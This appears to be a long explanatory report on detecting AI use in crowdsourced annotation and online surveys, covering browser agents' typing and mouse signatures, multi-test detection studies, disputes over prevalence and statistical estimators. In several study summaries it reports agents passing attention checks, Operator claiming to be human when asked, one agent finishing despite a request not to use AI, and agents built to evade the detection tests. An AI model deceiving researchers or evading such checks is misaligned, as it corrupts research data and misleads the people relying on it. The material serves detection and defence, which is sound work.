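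A low score therefore means that other workers confirmed little in a worker's labels that the model had not already supplied. Copying can cause this, but so can random clicking, an unusual viewpoint or honest agreement with the model. A high score does not rule out AI use either, since a worker may start from a chatbot's labels and correct its mistakes. Those labels may still be useful to a requester who mainly wants human information, even if using the chatbot broke the rules.

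A low score is stronger evidence of AI use if the log also shows that the worker copied nearly every item and left the page before each answer. But a worker who only looked up unfamiliar words and happened to agree with the model could leave much the same evidence.

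## AI agents that complete the task themselves

A worker who hands the whole task to an AI agent does not need to move text between a chatbot and the task page. The agent reads the question, chooses an answer and enters it, so the log may show no copying and no long absence from the page before a finished answer appears. But the log still records how the agent operated the browser, and current agents operate it very differently from people.

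### How an agent operates a page

An agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot of the page or reads its underlying code, and passes this to a language model. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or entering a sentence, and automation software performs it in the browser. This software can fill a text box in one step and place the pointer directly on a button, whereas a person presses keys one at a time and slides the pointer across the screen.

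Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured these differences on a website they built for the purpose. Seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and posted a reply in a forum. ChatGPT Agent and two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, pasted their text. Anthropic's Claude normally filled each box directly, which produced neither key presses nor a paste event. The other three agents sent key presses, and so did Claude when the forum task told the agents to type:

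| Who typed | Gap between keys | Time each key was down | Approximate speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms | 55 words a minute |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms | 220 words a minute |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms | 580 words a minute |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms | 770 words a minute |
| Claude | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms | 8,000 words a minute |

The speeds come from adding the two times and counting five characters as a word. The students typed at an ordinary pace, while even Manus, the slowest agent, typed far faster than most people. The agents' timing was also extremely regular, with a standard deviation of the gap below one millisecond for each agent that typed, compared with 79 milliseconds for the students.

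Skyvern's source code shows that the agent types only the last 20 characters of a longer text and inserts the rest at once. A 600-character answer would therefore have about 20 ÷ 600 = 0.03 keystrokes per character, so a requester could detect it by counting keystrokes, without measuring typing rhythm.

The agents' pointers jumped straight to each click, while the students' pointers left a continuous trail. This difference could help detect agents in labeling and rating tasks, where nobody types. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports a test by Prolific in which people averaged 85 mouse movements per page and most agents made 6 to 10. A rule based on mouse tracking caught 94% of the agent runs and wrongly flagged 4% of the people. Gordon warns that the cutoffs probably need to be reset for each survey, because a page with fewer questions needs less movement. A requester would also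 need a different rule for phone users, who have no pointer, and for people who navigate by keyboard.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trace the telltale signs of an agent to the automation software rather than to the model's reasoning. The software does not produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. If they are right, a more capable model will not by itself make the log look more human, but a software update could.

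Records from the page can also reveal differences that don't show up in network traffic. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that the agents from Anthropic and Google sent almost identical requests to the server but could be told apart by their mouse movements and key presses. Tools that block agents based on web traffic may be less effective. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free AI-bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, only Manus failed to complete the tasks, probably because it identifies itself to Cloudflare.

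Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour that told the seven agents and the students apart with an F1 score above 0.99. When they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the remaining one, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Part of that drop may come from the classifier confusing one agent with another, which would not matter to a requester who only wants to know whether a person did the work. Even so, a requester should test such a classifier on the actual annotation task before relying on it.

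### Answers that pass the usual checks

Typing data matter because an agent's answers can look entirely human. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had Operator, an early OpenAI browsing agent, complete a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. Operator passed every attention check, such as a question about how often it had flown to the moon. It claimed to be human whenever asked, although no prompt had told it to lie. Its stated age always matched the year of birth it gave later when the prompt described a person for it to play, but only 28% of the time when the prompt did not.

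In a test by Martherus and colleagues, Operator pasted all its text answers, even when the prompt told it to type them. All its sessions came from data-centre internet addresses. It averaged 6.6 minutes on a survey that the researchers finished in about 2.5, so a check for overly fast completion would not have caught it. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how many honest people would have failed the same checks.

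Xu and Malkin ran three newer agents on versions of their drone survey in February 2026, with 90 attempts each. Google's Gemini refused every time because the consent form asked for authentic human responses. Perplexity's agent finished 28 times and Claude 35 times. Perplexity's agent left paste events, so a script that records pastes would detect it. Claude left neither pastes nor ordinary key presses, but the script still logged its mouse events. A disabled script would record no mouse events, so Claude's logs differ from those of a worker who has disabled the script, but they are harder to distinguish from dictation.

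Disabling paste stopped Perplexity's agent completely but not Claude. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent still finished seven of 30. In response to the closing question about AI use, the agents disclosed it in 61 of the 63 surveys they finished. Such a question is easy to add, but Operator's 100 denials a year earlier show that the result depends on the agent.

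### Zhang and colleagues' twelve tests

The most thorough comparison of agents with people is by Zhang and colleagues (*PNAS*, October 2026), who put 12 detection tests into one survey. Some were questions, including attention checks, tasks that required hearing or seeing something, a question about AI use, and *reverse shibboleths*, which AI can answer but people normally cannot. Others were instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people cannot see. Three tests used behaviour on the page: reCAPTCHA v3 (Google's background bot score), how the respondent moved a slider, and typing.

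Zhang and colleagues surveyed 893 people on seven online platforms, in addition to the 211 they supervised in person. They also ran three commercial agents, Atlas, Comet and Manus, with short general instructions that included basic advice on not revealing themselves. In further runs, the agents received more detailed instructions and worked either alone or with help from a person. Independent experts who had not seen the survey built six more agents designed to avoid detection.

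Five tests separated people from agents well. Fewer than 2% of the people in the room failed each of them, compared with more than 40% of the commercial agents with general instructions. Typing was the best single test:

| Source of the responses | Participants | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
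| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | – | 100% | 100% |
| Atlas with human help | – | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Manus with human help | – | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Comet with human help | – | 100% | 100% |
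| Experts' agents, tests unknown to them | – | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues say the lower figures for Atlas and Manus may partly reflect a flaw in the survey's design. Human help could also have lowered the figures, since the log then includes some human typing. Another agent, built with full knowledge of the tests, went undetected, but it was slower than people and cost several times more to run than the survey paid.

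MTurk clearly differs from the other platforms. The ranking of the others is less certain because the samples were small. Verasight, Connect, Cint Theorem and Clickworker did not differ significantly from one another, and Prolific's 6.0% did not differ significantly from the 2.4% among participants tested in person.

The five-test totals seem to include people as well as agents. On Prolific, three of the 200 participants failed the typing test and 12 failed at least one of the five tests. Seven of those 12 were added to the total by a single multiple-choice question with a hidden instruction. Every commercial agent working alone failed the typing test, so these seven were probably not running such an agent. Someone who copies a question into a chatbot can copy the hidden instruction too, and a screen reader may read the instruction aloud to a blind participant.

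Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. The average on MTurk was well above that of the in-person participants, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses. They take this as evidence that undetected agents can change a survey's results. The flagged responses did change this result, but some of the high ratings may have been sincere, because people who use AI for surveys probably do think it more acceptable.

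### Why the in-person group matters

A test that catches every agent is of little use if many people fail it too. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, more than 16% of verified people failed some of the tests the researchers then discarded. On a platform with no agents, a requester using one of those tests might have reported that a sixth of participants were AI.

Prolific's comparison found the same problem with its visual illusions, which caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the people. Reverse shibboleths were 58% accurate in that comparison, little better than chance. But Martherus and colleagues recommended them after Operator answered two of their three correctly every time, and a multi-part version was Zhang and colleagues' second-best test. Tests with the same name can therefore perform differently, so researchers need to check their particular questions on people.

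The in-person participants also provide a comparison for the typing result. On its own, the 1.5% failure rate on Prolific could reflect fast typists or faulty logging. No in-person participant failed, so those explanations are unlikely unless online participants differ in their devices or habits. Online participants are at least freer to look up answers and paste text at home.

The tests may miss people who use a chatbot for only some answers, so a low failure rate on a platform does not rule out widespread chatbot use there.

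### The dispute over how common agents are

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) started the debate over AI agents that complete surveys themselves. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent that kept its answers consistent with an invented personal profile and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. The paper showed that an agent can pass ordinary quality checks. It did not measure how many agents were on any platform, and Westwood wrote that nobody had a precise measure.

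Westwood and Samuel Frederick followed it in *PNAS* in 2026 with an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. They concluded that AI contamination was "real and substantial", but these signals do not distinguish an agent from a person who pastes in a chatbot's reply by hand.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish between people who get AI help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run platform accounts with no person involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only an agent completing a survey from a link, and that an agent running its own account would also have to get past the platform's checks on identity, devices and past behaviour. They add that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that the audit did not publish its questionnaire, sampling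 or analysis.

*PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, and Rothschild and colleagues then published it themselves. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their distinction between AI help and agents is sound, even though Prolific has an obvious interest in the answer. Their point about account checks is less reassuring for a requester, because a verified worker with a long history can start an agent for one task, and an identity check would not detect it.

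In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets, because participants' reaction times showed unusual patterns from trial to trial. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov compared their data with data from a similar task done offline and argued that the unusual reaction times did not imply bots. Zhang and colleagues also used a comparison with people known to be human.

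In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original researchers accept that their markers could not establish the presence of bots, but they present videos of bots doing three typical experiments. The videos are evidence only that bots could be present in such studies. The researchers made these bots by prompting alone, which weakens Chetverikov's further argument that building a bot for a particular task would cost too much to be worthwhile.

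### Prolific's check and its 13-company study

Prolific launched a check for agents in February 2026, separate from its older check for AI-written text. The new check looks for signs of an automated browser and works on all types of question. Gordon, who works at Prolific, reports that it identified all 125 runs by five agents and flagged none of 125 participants. With no false positives among 125 people, the true rate is probably below about 2.4%. The participants were Prolific members with very high approval ratings, but nobody watched them do the task, and Prolific had built one of the five agents.

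The company then paid for a much larger study that used the check, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% everywhere else. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* counts the groups as 13 companies and gives the rates as under 1% at twelve and around 16% at MTurk.

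Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can verify these results because the company has not given outside researchers access to its tool. Westwood also pointed to Prolific's financial stake. Two of the study's seven authors work for Prolific, and another once advised it. The objection is reasonable, since Rothschild and colleagues criticized Westwood for withholding code and a closed detector is open to the same criticism.

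The low rates may be underestimates, because the check could have missed some agents. False alarms would only have raised the rates. The study found that the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that the researchers tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible, but the flagged responses would look the same if the check caught only crude automation and missed capable agents.

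The studies' results differ most for MTurk. Prolific's check flagged up to 16% there, Zhang and colleagues' typing test 37%, and Xu and Malkin's rules for chatbot use 83.7%. A likely explanation is that many MTurk workers were pasting from chatbots by hand, although the studies used different participants at different times. Prolific's check looks for automated browsers, so it should miss these workers, while a typing test should catch some of them and rules aimed at pasting should catch the most. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents among their 250 participants in the summer of 2025, before browsing agents were widely available.

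*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on Zhang and colleagues' study, treats the 6% to 41% as the extent of AI penetration and calls it significant on all the major platforms. That goes beyond the data, at least for Prolific, whose rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the in-person participants. It is more likely that agents were uncommon on the well-run platforms in 2026. Prolific reached the same conclusion, but Zhang and colleagues' evidence is stronger because other researchers can inspect their materials and data.

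### Using these tests in annotation

All of this evidence comes from surveys and staged web tasks. The typing test should also work for annotations that ask for a written explanation, since the text boxes are the same. It needs typed text, so a requester who collects only labels could ask for a short written reason on a few items.

An annotation job can also run for months with the same page and the same checks, while a survey may be over in a day. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests, because knowing the particular tests made the greatest difference to whether an agent escaped them. This advice applies even more strongly to a long job. Tchernichovski and Jacoby see a difficulty with it, since researchers need to publish their methods so that others can reproduce them, and each publication also informs the people who run agents.

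They expect agents to learn to imitate human typing, and note that the main protection now is cost, which is falling quickly. They suggest collecting physical evidence instead, such as video or eye tracking, but recognize that this would drive away some of the people online research most needs to reach, including undocumented workers and political minorities. It would also ask a lot of someone earning a dollar for a short task.

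Automated typing also does not prove that the answer came from a model. A worker who has difficulty using a keyboard might decide on a label, dictate the reason and have an agent enter both. The typing test would flag that worker just as it would flag one who never read the item.

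## Estimating how many answers in a pool are AI-made

Requesters can sometimes estimate how many of their answers came from a chatbot even when they can't say which ones. To do this, they need to know how often their detection test is wrong. They can then use the estimate to decide whether to keep a batch, how many extra answers to buy, and which platform to use next time.

Suppose 1,000 workers submit one answer each and 250 of the answers are AI-made. A test catches 80% of the AI-made answers and wrongly flags 4% of the human ones, so it flags 200 AI-made answers and 30 human ones, or 230 in total. Rejecting every flagged answer would punish 30 honest workers and let 50 chatbot users through. The flagged total is still fairly close to the true total of 250 because the two kinds of error partly cancel, and a requester who knows both error rates can correct the remaining difference.

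### Three estimators

The simplest estimator, *classify and count*, divides the number of flagged answers by the total number of answers, here 230 ÷ 1,000 = 23%. This estimate is exactly right only if the number of AI-made answers the test misses equals the number of human answers it wrongly flags. In a pool with no AI use, the same test would flag 40 of the 1,000 answers, giving an estimate of 4%.

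Many classifiers give each answer a probability of being AI-made, and a requester can average these probabilities instead of counting the answers above 0.5. If five answers have probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10, three are above 0.5, so counting gives 60%. The average is 2.50 ÷ 5 = 50%. Averaging takes into account that 0.55 is much less certain than 0.95.

This works only with *calibrated* probabilities, which means that about 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 really are AI-made. Neural networks are often too confident. A common remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before turning it into a probability:

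probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

With *z* = 4, the probability is 0.98 if *T* is 1 and 0.88 if *T* is 2. The developer chooses the *T* whose probabilities best fit a set of answers of known origin.

The third estimator corrects the count for the test's error rates. Let *p* be the true share of AI-made answers, *q* the share that the test flags, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the share of AI-made answers that the test misses. The flagged answers are the AI-made ones that it catches plus the human ones that it wrongly flags:

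q = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (q − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

In the example, *p* = (0.23 − 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.04 − 0.20) = 0.19 ÷ 0.76 = 25%, which is the true share. The denominator is the difference between how often the test flags AI-made answers (80%) and human ones (4%). As that difference shrinks, a small error in *q* changes the estimate more. A test that flags both kinds of answer equally often gives no estimate, because the denominator is zero.

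### When AI use is rare

The correction depends on the false positive rate, which the requester has to measure on answers known to be human. The next table shows the corrected estimates for two pools at different assumed rates, with the test missing 20% of AI-made answers in every case.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimate if the test flags 30% | Estimate if the test flags 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
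| 1% | 36.7% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 35.1% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 34.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 6% | 32.4% | −1.4% |

The assumed false-positive rate hardly matters when the test flags 30% of answers, but it matters a lot when the test flags 5%. In that case, a requester who assumes a rate of 2% would estimate that some answers are AI-made, while one who assumes 5% would estimate that none are. The estimate in the last row is negative because either the assumed rate is too high for this pool or chance produced unusually few flags.

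Measuring a test's false positive rate precisely takes many answers known to be human-written. If the test flags 8 of 200 such answers, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The known answers may also come from different people or a different task than the answers in the pool, and a larger sample does not fix that.

Zhang and colleagues found that 6.0% of participants on Prolific and 41.0% on MTurk failed their tests for AI agents, compared with 2.4% (five of 211) of people tested in person. If the tests miss no agents, the Prolific figure corrected for false positives is (0.060 − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024) = 3.7%. But five failures out of 211 are compatible with a true false positive rate of 0.8% to 5.4%, so the corrected figure could be anything from 0.6% to 5.2%, even before allowing for the small sample on Prolific. The same uncertainty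 moves the corrected MTurk figure only between 37.6% and 40.5%.

When AI use is rare, a strict test that misses many cases can give a better estimate than a balanced one. Suppose 2% of answers are AI-made, and a test catches only 40% of them but wrongly flags just 0.1% of human answers. A requester who mistakenly believed the false positive rate was 0.2% would still estimate that 1.8% of answers were AI-made. But the estimate then depends heavily on recall, which is hard to measure because it requires AI-made answers like those that workers actually submit.

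### Prolific in July 2023: how many summaries were AI-made

Veselovsky and colleagues applied all three estimators to Prolific workers in July 2023, shortly after the MTurk study of medical summaries. Their rates are out of date, but the two experiments are still a good example of how to estimate AI use in a pool.

In the first experiment, on 3 July, 168 workers, paid £9 an hour, each summarized one of 16 medical abstracts in at least 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI. The published version lists 161 workers but reports the same percentages. The larger number is probably right, because the main estimate of 33.3% is 56 of 168, and no whole number out of 161 gives that percentage.

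The researchers trained a classifier on 724 human summaries from the 2019 experiment and 1,440 that they generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, setting some aside for testing. On the examples they used to check it, its precision was above 99% and its recall above 96.5%. It gave these estimates for the new summaries:

| Estimator | Share AI-made | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counting summaries with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
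| Averaging calibrated probabilities | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Correcting the count for known errors | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

All three estimators rely on the same classifier, so their close agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent estimators would be. If the classifier made more mistakes on workers' summaries than on the researchers' examples, all three estimates would be wrong. The researchers also took the error rates for the correction from the training data, where a classifier normally makes fewer mistakes than on new text.

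Calibration has a similar weakness, because it depends on the mix of answers. About 62% of the classifier's training examples were AI-made. If the researchers calibrated it on a similar mix, a summary it rates 50% likely to be AI-made should be rated only about 21% likely in a pool where 30% of summaries are AI-made. The error matters only for doubtful cases, but it would raise the average probability.

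The keystroke logs offer better support. Of the workers who had copied and pasted text, 55% submitted summaries that the classifier labelled AI-made, compared with 9% of the others. The classifier was not given the logs, so they could not have directly affected its labels. About 53% of the workers had copied and pasted, far fewer than the 89% in the MTurk study.

The 9%, about seven people, also gives a rough upper limit on the classifier's false positive rate. Some of them may have retyped a chatbot's summary, but if all seven wrote their own, the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of human summaries. If it also missed 3.5% of AI-made summaries, the corrected estimate falls from 35.4% to 27.8%. AI use was still common under this pessimistic assumption, provided the classifier did no worse on human summaries that involved pasting.

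The researchers also ran GPTZero, which labelled 28.5% of the summaries AI-made. The preprint reports that both programs gave the label AI-made to the same 62% of summaries, which is impossible given their totals. The figures fit if the labels for "both AI" and "both human" were swapped. In that case, both programs labelled the same 24% of summaries AI-made and the same 62% human, and they gave different labels to roughly one in seven. Their totals were less than five percentage points apart because many of these differences cancelled out.

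### Requests, obstacles and what they hide

The second experiment, on 23 July, tested ways to discourage AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine conditions, each combining one of three kinds of request with one of three kinds of obstacle.

Some workers received no request. Others were asked indirectly, for the "best human generated responses possible" and a summary in their own words. A third group was asked directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor this. As an obstacle, some workers saw the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text, and others used a page that blocked copying and pasting. The rest faced no obstacle.

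The researchers measured AI use in three ways. They averaged the classifier's calibrated probabilities, asked workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and applied the strict rules on working time and ChatGPT traces described earlier. Four of the nine conditions show how much the answer depends on the measure:

| Condition | Classifier | Workers' own reports | Strict rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
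| No request or obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct request, copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0% |

Disabling copying and pasting reduced estimated AI use by 13% according to the classifier, 69% according to the workers' own reports, and 89% according to the strict rules. The ban probably reduced the evidence of AI use much more than AI use itself, because it removed the pastes that one of the strict rules relies on. Workers who get around the ban may also be less willing to admit using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues warn of both effects.

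These percentages are uncertain because each condition had only about 80 workers. The classifier's estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 21.0–34.6% with no restriction and 18.3–30.4% with the ban, so the ban may have reduced it substantially or not at all. An analysis of all nine conditions together gives firmer results. The direct request, the image and the ban each significantly lowered the classifier's estimate, but the indirect request did not. The direct request and the image together lowered it to 15.9%, a reduction of 42%.

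The true reduction may have been larger, because false positives remain when AI use falls. If 9% of human summaries were wrongly flagged in every condition, subtracting this from both estimates would leave 18.6% and 6.9%, a reduction of 63%. A requester comparing two versions of a task should therefore correct both estimates before judging how well a deterrent works.

Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential terms, such as the treatment and the outcome. The researchers suggest that the request made these workers reluctant to reuse the source's wording, even though the task allowed it. Summaries that the classifier labelled AI-made kept 40.1% of the essential terms, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled human, but they were also more like one another. Keeping chatbots out might therefore give a requester worse summaries, though a study of how people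 summarize needs the human-written ones.

Showing the text as an image is no longer much of an obstacle, since ChatGPT began accepting images in September 2023, two months after the experiment.

### Asking the workers

Self-reports are easy to collect and can reveal AI use that leaves no trace in the log. But many workers won't admit to using AI, even when researchers promise not to penalize honest answers. In the second experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers whom the strict rules had flagged admitted using it.

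If the 31 had all used AI and were typical of those who did, the 35% admission rate can correct the self-reports. The method is the same as for a test with 35% recall and no false positives. Self-reported use averaged 8.1% across the nine conditions, and dividing that by 0.355 gives 23%, close to the classifier's average of 22%.

The match is partly luck. An admission rate based on 31 people has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 55%, which puts the corrected figure between 15% and 42%. The numbers of admissions are also inconsistent. The researchers count 31 admissions among workers the rules had not flagged, which makes 42 in all, or 5.8% of the sample. Correcting that percentage would give 16%.

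In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the participants said they sometimes did this and fewer than 10% said they did it very often. The most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts. The much-quoted 34% is therefore the share of people who had ever had such help, some of it only with wording, and not the share of answers that chatbots wrote.

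*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports a July 2026 survey designed to give people a safer way to admit AI use. The researchers asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the platform, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a *list experiment*, in which people report only how many statements in a list are true of them. Some lists include an extra statement about AI use. If people count 1.20 true statements on average without it and 1.34 with it, about 14% must have counted the extra statement, but nobody can tell who did.

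The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.7–18.7%), not significantly higher than the direct question. Lying therefore does not seem to explain much of the low figure. But the researchers also had the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly, and 68.4% of these workers had used it to help with at least one submission. About 63% of the surveyed workers said they used ChatGPT weekly. If the 408 were typical of weekly users, at least 43% (0.63 × 0.684) of all surveyed workers should have answered yes.

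The workers who shared their histories had taken part in many studies, so they may not be typical. Still, people probably forget a brief exchange with ChatGPT, or don't think of it as help. A list experiment protects people who would otherwise lie, but it can't recover uses that people have forgotten.

### Why published rates differ

The main published figures run from 0% to 83.7%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers measured:

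| Source | Date | Platform | Task | Deterrent | What counted as AI use | Rate | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, MTurk study | June 2023 | MTurk | Medical summaries | None | Classifier's verdict | 33–46% of answers | Either |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first Prolific study | July 2023 | Prolific | Medical summaries | None | Classifier's verdict or probability | 33–35% of answers | Either |
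| Veselovsky and colleagues, second Prolific study | July 2023 | Prolific | Medical summaries | Direct request and image | Classifier's probability | 15.9% of answers | Either |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | By 2024 | Prolific | Past surveys | Varied | Self-report of ever using AI | 34% of people | Lower bound for people, not a rate for answers |
| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | By 2025 | Prolific | Open question | None | Any copying or pasting | 45% of people | Upper bound for pasted AI text |
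| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | Behavioural studies | Yes | Text the worker could not have typed | 9% of people | Either: misses retyping, includes own drafts |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Privacy survey | None | Repeated pasting or self-report | 8% of people | Probably low |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Privacy survey | Request | Repeated pasting or self-report | 0% of people | Probably low |
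| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | MTurk | Privacy survey | None | Repeated pasting or self-report | 83.7% of people | Either: careless "yes" answers, linked accounts |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | MTurk | Privacy survey | Pasting disabled | Researchers' reading of answers and logs | At least 27.5% of people | Lower bound |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published 2026 | Seven platforms | Survey | None known | Failing any of five tests for agents | 6–41% of people | Probably high for agents |
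| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Published 2026 | Ten platforms | Survey | None known | Automated browser | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere | May miss capable agents |
| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, survey | July 2026 | Prolific | Past studies | Varied | Self-report of ever using AI | 11–14% of people | Lower bound for people |
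| The same study, ChatGPT histories | December 2022 to February 2026 | Prolific | More than 127,000 studies | Varied | ChatGPT answered or materially contributed | 1.0% of submissions | Either: misses other chatbots, covers only weekly users |

The platform matters a great deal, as the tenfold gap between Prolific and MTurk in Xu and Malkin's survey suggests.

On Prolific, the rate of AI use probably depends most on the task. The medical summaries, which suit chatbots unusually well, produced some of the highest estimates for the platform. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) likewise puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd tasks. The 1.0% is an average over every kind of study that the 408 workers took, including many that gave them little reason to consult a chatbot. A requester who collects written explanations should expect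 a higher rate, but the medical summaries don't show how much higher.

The ChatGPT histories show no detectable trend in assisted submissions over more than three years, although chatbots improved greatly in that time. The 2023 estimates may therefore be high mainly because of the task and the method rather than their date. The histories cover only ChatGPT use on Prolific, and they end in February 2026, before agents were common.

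The share of workers who have ever used AI is easy to confuse with the share of answers that are AI-made, but the first can be large even when the second is tiny. Someone who has a 1% chance of using ChatGPT on each study has a 68% chance of having used it at least once after 115 studies. The 408 workers had completed more than 1,700 studies each on average.

Routine quality checks also change the estimated rate. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the rate in Westwood and Frederick's audit is probably inflated because nothing indicates that they applied the usual checks first. A rate measured before those checks covers all the answers that arrive, while one measured afterwards covers the data a requester would use. Both are useful, but comparing one with the other reveals little about the platforms.

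The 1.0% estimate has the most direct evidence, since the researchers could read what workers had asked ChatGPT during each study. A language model classified the exchanges and agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100 submissions. Even if it missed some cases, the true figure for ChatGPT could not be much higher, because workers sent ChatGPT a message during only 1.76% of submissions. The bigger gap in the evidence is other software, since more than three quarters of the 408 workers used another chatbot at least monthly and the researchers did not have those histories.

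Those histories also show why it is hard to estimate a rate from a small pool. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. The researchers calculated the published 95% confidence interval, 0.72–1.32%, by resampling whole workers. Treating all 712,930 submissions as independent would have given an interval of about 0.97–1.02%, which is far too narrow.

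Annotation pools are especially prone to this error because one person may label hundreds of items. If 50 workers label 200 items each, the requester has 10,000 labels from only 50 people. A single worker who copies every label from a chatbot accounts for 2% of the data, and whether such a worker joins the pool depends largely on chance.

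## From a flag to a decision about one worker

An estimate of AI use across a whole pool of workers can be a few points off and still be useful, but a wrong decision about one worker can make an honest person lose the fee and eventually the account. How strongly a flag counts as evidence against a worker depends on how common AI use is in the pool, as well as on how accurate the test is.

### What one flag is worth

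Prolific's check for AI-written text is a good example because the company publishes its error rates. Haycraft Mee (2026) writes in *Introducing authenticity checks* that the check looks for 15 kinds of behaviour. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, a document for researchers to cite, reports that the check had 98.7% precision in testing, a 0.6% false positive rate and 78.9% recall.

Bayes' rule gives the precision to expect in a different pool:

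odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

The odds before the flag are the number of AI-made answers in the pool divided by the number of human ones. The fraction in brackets, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the test is to flag an AI-made answer than a human one. For Prolific's check, it is 0.789 ÷ 0.006 = 131.5.

If 5% of answers are AI-made, the odds before the flag are 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053. After the flag they are 6.9, or about seven AI-made answers for every human one, which is a precision of 87%. Even a recall of 90% would only raise the precision to 89%. For the precision to reach 98.7%, about 37% of the answers in Prolific's test must have been AI-made.

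Prolific's figures don't quite fit together, however. The company also reports an overall accuracy of 88.4%, but a test set that was 37% AI-made would give 92%. The precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 52% of the test answers were AI-made and that the false positive rate was about 1.1%. Prolific may have combined figures from different tests, or 0.6% may be the number of false alarms divided by all the answers instead of by the genuine ones. The difference matters most when AI use is rare:

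| Share of answers that are AI-made | Precision if the false positive rate is 0.6% | Precision if it is 1.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 97% | 95% |
| 5% | 87% | 79% |
| 1% | 57% | 42% |

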